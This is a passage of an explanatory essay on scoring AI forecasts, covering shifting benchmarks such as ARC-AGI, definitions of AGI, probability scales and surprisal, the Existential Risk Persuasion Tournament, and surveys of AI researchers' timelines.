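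The philosopher John Searle does well on this check. He dismissed Deep Blue in 1996 on the ground that human intelligence requires consciousness, and he had already published a book, *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, arguing against mechanical thought. Whatever one makes of the argument, he did not invent it to explain away a chess result. (It also means that no chess result could ever have counted as evidence for him.)

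Hofstadter's case is weaker, because he changed his mind while watching chess programs improve over a decade. A late objection needs support beyond the fact that a machine met the criterion. Davis's question about checkmate provides that support by identifying an ability that the criterion was supposed to guarantee and that the machine lacked. If a critic can't point to such a gap, habituation is the likelier explanation for the objection.

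It also helps if critics say what achievement would count next. After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested a computer that could play the board game Go or fill in a tax form without triggering an audit. *Blues for Deep Blue*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that the 1997 match led Selmer Bringsjord to propose writing fiction as the true test. Such proposals are now criteria with known dates, and later readers can hold people to them.

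### When a harder benchmark replaces a solved one

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on it. He wrote that a human-level solver would mean people could program an AI just by showing it a handful of examples, across a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

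By the end of 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had scored above 90%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. The two people who tried the original private tasks scored close to that, at 97% and 98%. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) granted that such systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", but held that they reasoned well only in areas their training data covered and that new benchmarks were needed. The same group had released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles in the same format, in early 2025. In March 2026 it added ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which the player must work out the goal.

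In 2019, Chollet had already published much of the case for replacing the benchmark. He warned that the tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts and that nobody had established whether scores predicted anything outside the test. He also said he meant to keep adding tasks, and even suggested an interactive format. Some of his warnings were broad enough to cover almost any outcome. For example, he called his claims about a human-level solver "highly speculative" and said they might prove entirely wrong. He was more specific in arguing that a good test should not let developers reach a high score through unlimited practice data, and he tried to design tasks that would be hard to generate artificially. The team that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 relied heavily on artificially generated data. This is independent evidence of a weakness, so the benchmark's designers had better grounds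 for moving on than familiarity with high scores.

A reader who follows only the newest version of the benchmark will still get the wrong impression of progress. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A few months later, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark, launched ARC-AGI-3 and announced that the best AI systems scored 0.26%, against 100% for humans. No system had got worse, but the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a new version will start with low scores however much the systems have improved. Scores on the newer tests have since risen, as they did on the first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026.

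Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes. The same model scored 99.9% with a different setup. Anyone measuring progress since March should compare 0.26% with 62.7%, and should also check whether the earlier models could keep notes. The scoring has also changed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original standard, the second-best human player, was so strict that one unlucky early choice could ruin a score.

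### What people mean by AGI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, depend even more on wording. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. This is a matter of degree, and he set no level at which a system becomes an AGI. The 2026 report by Chollet and colleagues credits the 2019 paper with defining AGI itself, as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for. The two definitions are similar, but only the later one describes something that could arrive in a given year, and even it doesn't specify how efficient the system must be. Somebody scoring a 2020 forecast of "AGI in Chollet's sense" should start from the 2019 text.

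OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When the company announced GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it highlighted the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 but gave no result for GDPval, a test built from paid professional tasks. The news site EconoTimes (2026) observes that this leaves open whether the model meets OpenAI's own definition. A commentator who takes the ARC-AGI-3 score to mean that AGI has arrived is replacing a standard about work with one about learning new games. Changing the definition can therefore make AGI easier to reach as well as harder, and a forecaster who expected AGI late may look right or wrong depending on which definition the reader uses.

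### Points, ratios and pass marks

Even when the test and the criterion are fixed, the scale affects how large a change looks. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd writes that one of his mistakes was overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% can be the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Someone who counts percentage points sees the first rise as a gain of two and expects 12% to follow 10%, while someone who counts doublings expects 20%.

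Ratios stop working near the top, because a score of 90% cannot double. Odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed, avoid this problem. A score of 80% means odds of 4, and a score of 90% means odds of 9.

| Change in score | Points gained | Score multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
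| 80% to 90% | 10 | 1.13 | 2.25 |

None of these three scales is the true one. Odds treat the step from 80% to 90% as equal to the step from 10% to 20%, which is reasonable only if the hard tasks are spread out in difficulty much as the easy ones are. If the last tenth of a benchmark consists of questions with wrong answer keys, the final points are meaningless on any scale. A writer who chooses among the three after seeing the result can make the same gain look very small or very large.

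Some benchmarks use a scoring scale that distorts the size of improvements. The Decoder explains that ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. Halving the AI's actions to 50 raises its score by 3 points, to 4%, but the same proportional improvement from 20 actions to 10 raises it by 75 points, from 25% to 100%.

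Reducing a quantity to pass or fail also makes change look bigger. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments in which 799 people saw climate data either as temperatures or as a record of whether a lake froze each winter. The underlying trends were equivalent, but people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher. They also thought the temperature had changed more, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the same research. The researchers suggest that yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden shifts. Google's rise from 28 to 35 points at the Olympiad looks more abrupt when people describe it as "no gold" followed by "gold".

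### Writing the record before looking at the outcome

The following steps fix the standard before the result can influence it. If possible, someone who doesn't know the result should do the first three.

1. Using documents from the forecast date or earlier, write down the best system and its score. Include the conditions, such as tools, memory and the number of attempts. (Chollet allowed three attempts per grid in 2019, while the current rules allow two.)

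2. Copy the criterion in its original words, along with any doubts its author expressed. If it has more than one reasonable reading, as survey milestones and market rules often do, write out each reading.

3. Choose the scale. Use the forecaster's own if there is one, and otherwise say why another suits the quantity.

4. Look up the outcome on the same test under the same conditions. If nobody runs that test any more, record the gap and leave it unfilled, because a score on its successor answers a different question.

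Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, recorded a forecast that makes the standard of comparison easy to fix. In January 2026 she forecast the longest "time horizon" that METR would measure by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the starting point as about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. She reasoned in doublings, and going from 5 to 24 hours takes about 2.3 of them.

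By February, METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. That was a rise of 1.3 doublings, more than half of what she had expected for the whole year, but only 7 of the 19 hours. A reader who came to the forecast in March and started from the 12-hour model would think she had predicted a single doubling by December, when in January she had predicted progress slightly faster than the long-run trend.

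The 12-hour figure should be reported with its error range, 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. When a model is this close to a test's ceiling, the most accurate entry for a later system may be "beyond what the test can measure". That is enough to show that a forecast was too low, but not by how much.

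## Calculating how surprising an outcome was

Once a forecast and a result refer to the same test under the same conditions, there are several ways to measure the gap between them. A miss that looks very large on one measure can look small on another. The tail probability suits a single quantity, such as a benchmark score. Surprisal is more useful for comparing forecasters who gave small probabilities. A count of years suits questions about dates, and the Brier score suits long lists of yes-or-no questions.

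The 2022 panel that thought an AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's record is good enough to try out all four.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages, discussing the questions in teams and revising their own forecasts as they went (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for well-written reasons. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

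Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either side's views. The two groups therefore stayed distinct enough to score separately.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The most striking AI results concern the Olympiad and three benchmarks for language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY asks questions about long reading passages. The Institute reports the probability that each group assigned to what happened, and the surprisals in bits are calculated from those probabilities.

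| Outcome | Superforecasters | Bits | Domain experts | Bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25.0% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Average | 9.7% | 3.7 | 24.6% | 2.2 |

### Tail probability

A tail probability is the probability that a forecast gave to an outcome at least as extreme as the one that occurred. A figure like 9.3% for a benchmark score has to be a tail probability, because any exact score would have had a probability close to zero. The tail probability also gives the outcome's percentile in the forecast. The MATH result was at about the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the experts' 79th.

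If forecasters are calibrated, their tail probabilities over many questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average 50%. On the three benchmarks, the superforecasters' tail probabilities averaged 12% and the experts' averaged 30%.

Estimating a tail probability from a real forecast often takes some guesswork. In the earlier example, Ana put her 75th percentile at 65 points and her 90th at 75. A result of 70 is halfway between them, so its tail probability is around 17%. A result of 80 is above the highest percentile she gave, so calculating an exact figure requires assuming a shape for the rest of her curve. Very small tail probabilities are therefore less precise than they look.

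The calculation also depends on when the analyst chooses the direction of surprise. An analyst who would have been equally ready to report that forecasters expected too much progress has two chances of finding a surprise, and should double the smaller tail probability. This raises the superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH to 18.6%.

The main weakness of the tail probability is that it doesn't penalise vague forecasts. Suppose Ben thinks every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A result of 80 has a tail probability of 20% under his forecast, which looks better than Ana's, even though his forecast gives no information about which scores are more likely. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY could mean that they expected a high score, or that they were very uncertain and spread their probability widely.

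### Surprisal in bits

Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

*s* = −log₂ *p*

An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of a quarter has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The Olympiad gold medal had a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters, which makes it more surprising than a fair coin landing heads five times in a row but less surprising than six.

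The logarithm is useful because equal differences in probability are not equally important. The gaps between 2.3% and 8.6% and between 50% and 56% are both about six percentage points. But someone who said 8.6% thought the event almost four times as likely as someone who said 2.3% did, and their surprisals differ by 1.9 bits, compared with 0.2 bits for 50% and 56%.

For a yes-or-no event, that difference measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecaster over the other. The Olympiad gold medal is real but not overwhelming evidence in favour of the experts. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the Olympiad should now favour the experts by odds of 3.7 to 1 (8.6 divided by 2.3).

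For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the surprisals in the table come from tail probabilities, so they need a different baseline. A calibrated forecaster's tail probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average surprisal, −log₂ *p*, is 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits. Across the four outcomes, the superforecasters averaged 3.7 bits and the experts 2.2.

That comparison is slightly unfair to both groups, because 1.44 bits is the wrong average to expect for the Olympiad, which was a yes-or-no question. If an event really has a 2.3% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives it that probability expects 5.4 bits of surprisal 2.3% of the time and almost none otherwise, for an average of 0.16 bits. On the three benchmark scores alone, the superforecasters averaged 3.2 bits and the experts 1.8. The standard deviation of a calibrated forecaster's surprisal on one such score is also 1.44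 bits, so an average of 1.8 over three questions is ordinary.

Surprisal has the opposite fault to the tail probability because it is very sensitive to small probabilities, which nobody can state precisely. If the superforecasters had given the gold medal a 1% chance, the surprisal would have been 6.6 bits, and at 4% it would have been 4.6. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong has an infinite surprisal, which makes the average infinite regardless of the other questions.

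### Years early or late

For questions about when something will happen, people usually report how far the actual date fell from the forecasters' median. This is the easiest of the four measures to understand. For example, the gold medal came eighteen years before forecasters' July 2021 median.

How surprising a date was depends on the range that forecasters considered plausible, as well as on how many years they were off. Forecasters in the tournament predicted when a single AI system would first pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. If the date turns out to be 2030, it will be 30 years before the superforecasters'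 median and outside their interval. It will be 16 years before the experts' median but inside their interval, so an expert could fairly say that the forecast had allowed for it.

Comparing the actual wait with the expected one can also help. In 2021 the median forecaster expected to wait 22 years for the gold medal, but waited only four. In July 2024 the expected wait was about two years, and the actual wait was one. The error shrank partly because the much shorter expected wait left less room for error.

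Events that haven't happened yet also make the calculation harder. If a forecaster expected something in 2024 and it still hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the forecast is off by at least two years, but nobody knows yet by exactly how much. An average taken only over events that have happened leaves out those still overdue, which makes progress look faster relative to forecasts than it has been.

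### The Brier score

The measures so far describe individual outcomes. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, grades a forecaster on many yes-or-no questions at once. If *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for "no" to the one for "yes", which doubles every score, so check which version a tournament used.)

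Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose Ana believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 10%, it is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. Surprisal, which uses a logarithm instead of a square, has the same property.

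A raw Brier score is hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* suggests first taking the score's square root. A superforecaster score of 0.086 becomes about 0.29, which is what someone would get by always giving 29% to events that don't happen and 71% to events that do.

Brier scores can be compared only between people who answered the same questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters in earlier tournaments and 0.195 for those of regular ones. The difference between 0.146 and 0.086 does not show that superforecasters have improved, because one set of questions may have been easier.

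The Brier score is also poor at detecting a single shocking miss. On the gold medal, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts scored 0.84, which are close even though the experts' probability was almost four times as high. Averaged with 37 other questions, the superforecasters' miss would add only 0.025 to their score.

### Combining the four outcomes

None of the superforecasters' four misses is astonishing by itself, except perhaps the one on the Olympiad. Would a calibrated group hardly ever make all four?

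How surprising the four outcomes were together depends on how often a calibrated forecaster would get a product of probabilities as small as the one observed. For the superforecasters, that product is about 0.00003. The product is misleading on its own, because even the most ordinary results multiply to something small. If every outcome fell exactly on the forecasters' median, the product would be one half to the fourth power, or 6%.

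A method named after the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the answer, provided that the outcomes are independent. Let *P* be the product of *k* tail probabilities, and let *L* be −ln *P*. Then the chance of a product this small or smaller is

*P* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2! + … + *L*ᵏ⁻¹/(*k* − 1)!)

For the superforecasters, *P* is 0.000031 and *L* is 10.4. The bracket comes to about 252, so the result is 0.008, or roughly 0.01. For the experts, *P* is 0.0020, *L* is 6.2 and the bracket is about 67, which gives 0.13. (Textbooks usually write the same calculation as −2 ln *P*, compared with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom.)

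A calibrated group would do at least as badly as the superforecasters about once in 130 tries, and at least as badly as the experts about once in eight. Statisticians call these probabilities p-values. Neither is the probability that the group was calibrated, which also depends on how plausible that was before the results were known.

The superforecasters' p-value overstates the evidence against them, in part because of how the Olympiad question was selected. The tournament asked in which year an AI would win gold. By mid-2025, that question could be scored only if the medal had come early, since otherwise it would still be open. Benchmark scores for a fixed date don't have this problem because they could have come in low as easily as high. A date question that can be counted only if the result is surprising should be left out. Without the gold medal, the p-values rise to 0.04 for the superforecasters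 and 0.28 for the experts.

Fisher's formula doesn't fit a yes-or-no event, because it assumes that a tail probability could take any value between 0 and 1. If the Institute had committed in 2022 to scoring "gold by mid-2025" whatever the result, using the formula would favour the superforecasters, since the exact p-value for all four outcomes would be about 0.003, lower than the formula gives. So whether the Olympiad belongs in the calculation depends on whether the scorers would still have counted it if no AI had won gold.

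A pass mark also makes the measured surprise depend on tiny differences in score. As *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) recounts, Google's systems missed gold by one point in 2024. If forecasters had been asked how many points the systems would score, the measured surprise would have been nearly the same with or without that point.

### Outcomes with a common cause

The other reason to discount the p-value is that the outcomes were not independent. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measure language models, and language models also won the gold medals. If developers improve those models faster than expected, all the scores rise together.

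The tournament's own record contains likely common causes. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports participants' forecasts of the resources behind AI. The median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The research group Epoch AI estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the tournament forecast had proved inaccurate before its deadline.

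The superforecasters also expected spending on training to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. They expected better algorithms to make training between 1.2 and 1.6 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5. These are mostly forecasts of growth up to 2030, so they don't prove what anyone assumed about 2023 or 2024. But someone who expects budgets to grow slowly and algorithms to improve slowly will probably expect low scores on every benchmark, and Fisher's formula then counts that single misjudgement three or four times.

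To estimate how much this matters, suppose that the surprisals of the three benchmark scores have a correlation of *r* with one another. An approximate correction is to divide −2 ln *P* by 1 + 2*r* and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 6/(1 + 2*r*) degrees of freedom. If *r* is 1, the three scores amount to a single observation, and the p-value is the geometric mean of the three tail probabilities.

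| Outcomes combined | Assumed correlation | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| Three benchmark scores | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Three benchmark scores | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Three benchmark scores | 1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be below 0.5. The benchmark results are therefore about as surprising as a single result at the superforecasters' 90th percentile. That is a fair reason to suspect that the superforecasters underestimated language models, but it doesn't establish that they did. The results are almost no evidence that the experts underestimated them.

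Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the tournament's forecasts for MATH and MMLU a year after registering his own forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters had again underestimated progress, while machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated. This makes the diagnosis more credible, but one person's low forecasts for 2023 and 2024 are not two separate mistakes.

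### Being wrong and being badly calibrated

The superforecasters thought the gold medal would not happen, and they were wrong. As with Ana's exam, that does not show that they were badly calibrated. If each of the 38 resolved questions had included one independent event with a probability of 2.3%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have had a 59% chance of seeing at least one occur.

This is why a single unlikely event proves little, especially if people noticed the forecast only after the event. A reader with no other estimate in mind has learned mainly that something improbable happened. The event can prove more to a reader who already had a specific rival estimate. Someone who suspected that the real chance of gold was 40%, for example, should take the medal seriously, because it was seventeen times as likely on that estimate as on the superforecasters'.

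A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be less accurate than a slightly miscalibrated one. Suppose ten out of forty possible events happen. Ben gives every event a 25% chance, so he is perfectly calibrated. Ana gives ten of the events a 70% chance, and eight of those happen. She gives the other thirty a 10% chance, and two of those happen. Her calibration is slightly off, since her 70% should have been 80% and her 10% should have been about 7%. But her Brier score is better, at 0.09 compared with Ben's 0.19, because her forecasts separated the likely events from the unlikely ones and his didn't.

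Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out when forecasts on different subjects are pooled. Both groups in the tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Someone who pooled the two subjects and checked only how many results exceeded the median forecast might find about half, as calibration requires. Too many outcomes would still lie far above or far below what forecasters expected, so each subject should be checked separately before the two are combined.

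### What a group median hides

The tournament's group figures are generally medians, so a statement about what "the superforecasters" thought can hide wide disagreement. The median is 8.6% if five people all say 8.6%, but also if they say 1%, 2%, 8.6%, 40% and 60%. In the second case, two people considered gold a serious possibility, two nearly ruled it out, and the group's surprisal of 3.5 bits describes only the person in the middle.

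Small groups make this worse. Hadshar lists between 27 and 34 superforecasters on the tournament's two questions about the arrival of very capable AI, but only nine AI experts on one and five on the other. With five people, the "expert view" can move a long way if the middle person changes their mind.

Discussion also affected the two groups differently. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. On whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence existed, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the experts' roughly tripled. Forecasters who agree after months of discussion may be relying on the same evidence or making the same mistakes, so thirty similar forecasts from one group are weaker evidence than thirty independent ones.

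Even the individual probabilities are less reliable than a calculation in bits implies. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 3% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but 3.8% that it would do so before 2070. The longer period includes the shorter one, so if the same 78 people answered both questions, at least one of them contradicted themselves. When a probability changes with the wording of a question, a difference of a few tenths of a bit in the surprise calculated from it isn't meaningful.

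A group's median forecast is more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants, because some of their errors cancelled out. So a typical participant was less accurate than the group figures suggest.

### The rest of the scorecard

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, less than half the actual cost and lower than the superforecasters' median. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

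A factor of 60 measures error rather than surprise, though it sounds far worse than anything in the AI results. An expert whose range ran from almost nothing to several million tonnes might have given the actual figure a reasonable probability. Without the rest of the distribution, nobody can convert the miss into bits and compare it with the score on MATH.

Overall, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily explain. The superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

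However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can score very well on such questions by applying a simple rule. The no-change rule would have been a poor guide to the AI benchmarks, where scores rose beyond both groups' medians.

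The experts could do better on AI and still only match the superforecasters overall, because the four AI outcomes in the table are a small part of the 38 questions. In both AI and climate technology, the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on language models and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood their field better. But the equal accuracy overall suggests that specialists may simply expect more from whatever they work on, in which case the AI experts were lucky that their field advanced quickly. The two groups of experts were largely different people, and two subjects are too few to tell which explanation is right.

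## Reading archived surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a better record of what the AI field as a whole expected than the 2022 tournament, which included too few AI specialists to show this. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Most of the questions have stayed the same, so thousands of researchers have answered nearly identical questions at known dates.

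The surveys ask about two general milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask when AI will be able to do several dozen narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and what researchers think about alignment and the risk of extinction.

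### Who answered

Grace's team invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022, the venues were the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. For the third survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the team added three more conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation of labour by |
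|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The December 2024 survey had over 1,000 respondents. Each survey published so far has drawn substantial attention, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world that year.

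A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a mailing to 20,000 people. It matters only if those who replied expected something different from those who didn't. To reduce that risk in 2023, the team described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", and offered each respondent $50. They found two groups that were less likely to reply and held different views. Women replied at about 66% of the usual rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate, and those who did reply expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents. If everyone had replied, the survey would therefore probably have produced a slightly earlier date. Nobody can check whether people who ignored the invitation differed in ways that don't show up in their demographics.

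Changes between surveys mostly reflect answers from different people, since only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. The wider pool in 2023 seems to have made little difference, because respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

### From three answers to one curve

The 2047 date comes from a calculation with several steps, and another analyst could reasonably make different choices at some of them.

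Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. A researcher might see a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers in 2023 among people asked to name years. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This is a lopsided curve with a long right tail, and two numbers determine its shape. The team picks the two numbers that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. They then average the fitted probabilities across respondents for each future year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

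In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data with different choices at each step. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but often misses the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Even so, using more flexible curves barely changed the pooled result.

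The method of averaging matters more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by some year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 82%. The mean is 30% but the median is 5%, because the two high answers pull the mean up. In the real data, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because the team recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years, which makes the mean answer for an even chance of full automation about 784,000 years.

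The pooled curve may match hardly any respondent's forecast, whichever average one uses. When Adamczewski plotted individual probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, they clustered near zero and near certainty. The pooled curve for HLMI is also very wide, with a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110, so quoting only "2047" leaves out most of what the survey recorded.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

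Half the respondents, chosen at random, estimate the year by which an event will have a given probability of having happened. The rest estimate the probability that it will have happened by a given year. If people had settled views, the two questions would give the same curve of probability over time.

In 2023, the survey got different forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depending on how it asked the question. Respondents asked when HLMI would have an even chance of existing gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for its probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the first group's even chance falls in 2040 and the second group's in 2057. The headline date of 2047 is a compromise between the two, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate.

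Asking for a probability usually produces later forecasts, but not always. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compared the two framings for ten of the 2016 milestones and found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and the public when AI would have experiences of its own, found no significant difference between the framings. Anyone using an archived survey therefore has to check the effect for each question, since no standard correction exists.

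Comparisons over time are safer when the framing stays the same. The 2023 results also hold up under a stricter comparison, because the later of the two HLMI forecasts, at 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Published researchers' answers did move earlier in those fourteen months under either framing.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the two general milestones is much larger. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour an even chance by 2116, 69 years later. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI.

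Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they point out several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated and give a date for that too. They are then unlikely to give an earlier date for all occupations.

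Some respondents may also have misread the question. The instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists with time to study the question can read it this way, a busy researcher answering the survey could too.

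*Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compares the gap to one in a 2010 opinion poll, where support for letting "gays" serve in the military was higher than support for letting "homosexuals" serve. People without a settled opinion make one up when asked, and the wording influences their answer. A gap of decades suggests that many AI researchers were doing the same.

Adamczewski merges the two questions, which gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Merging them assumes that both measure the same belief, which is debatable, but it prevents anyone from choosing the date that suits them. Adamczewski found that writers have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the other date, 2116. Someone who wants to show that researchers were too cautious can quote only 2116.

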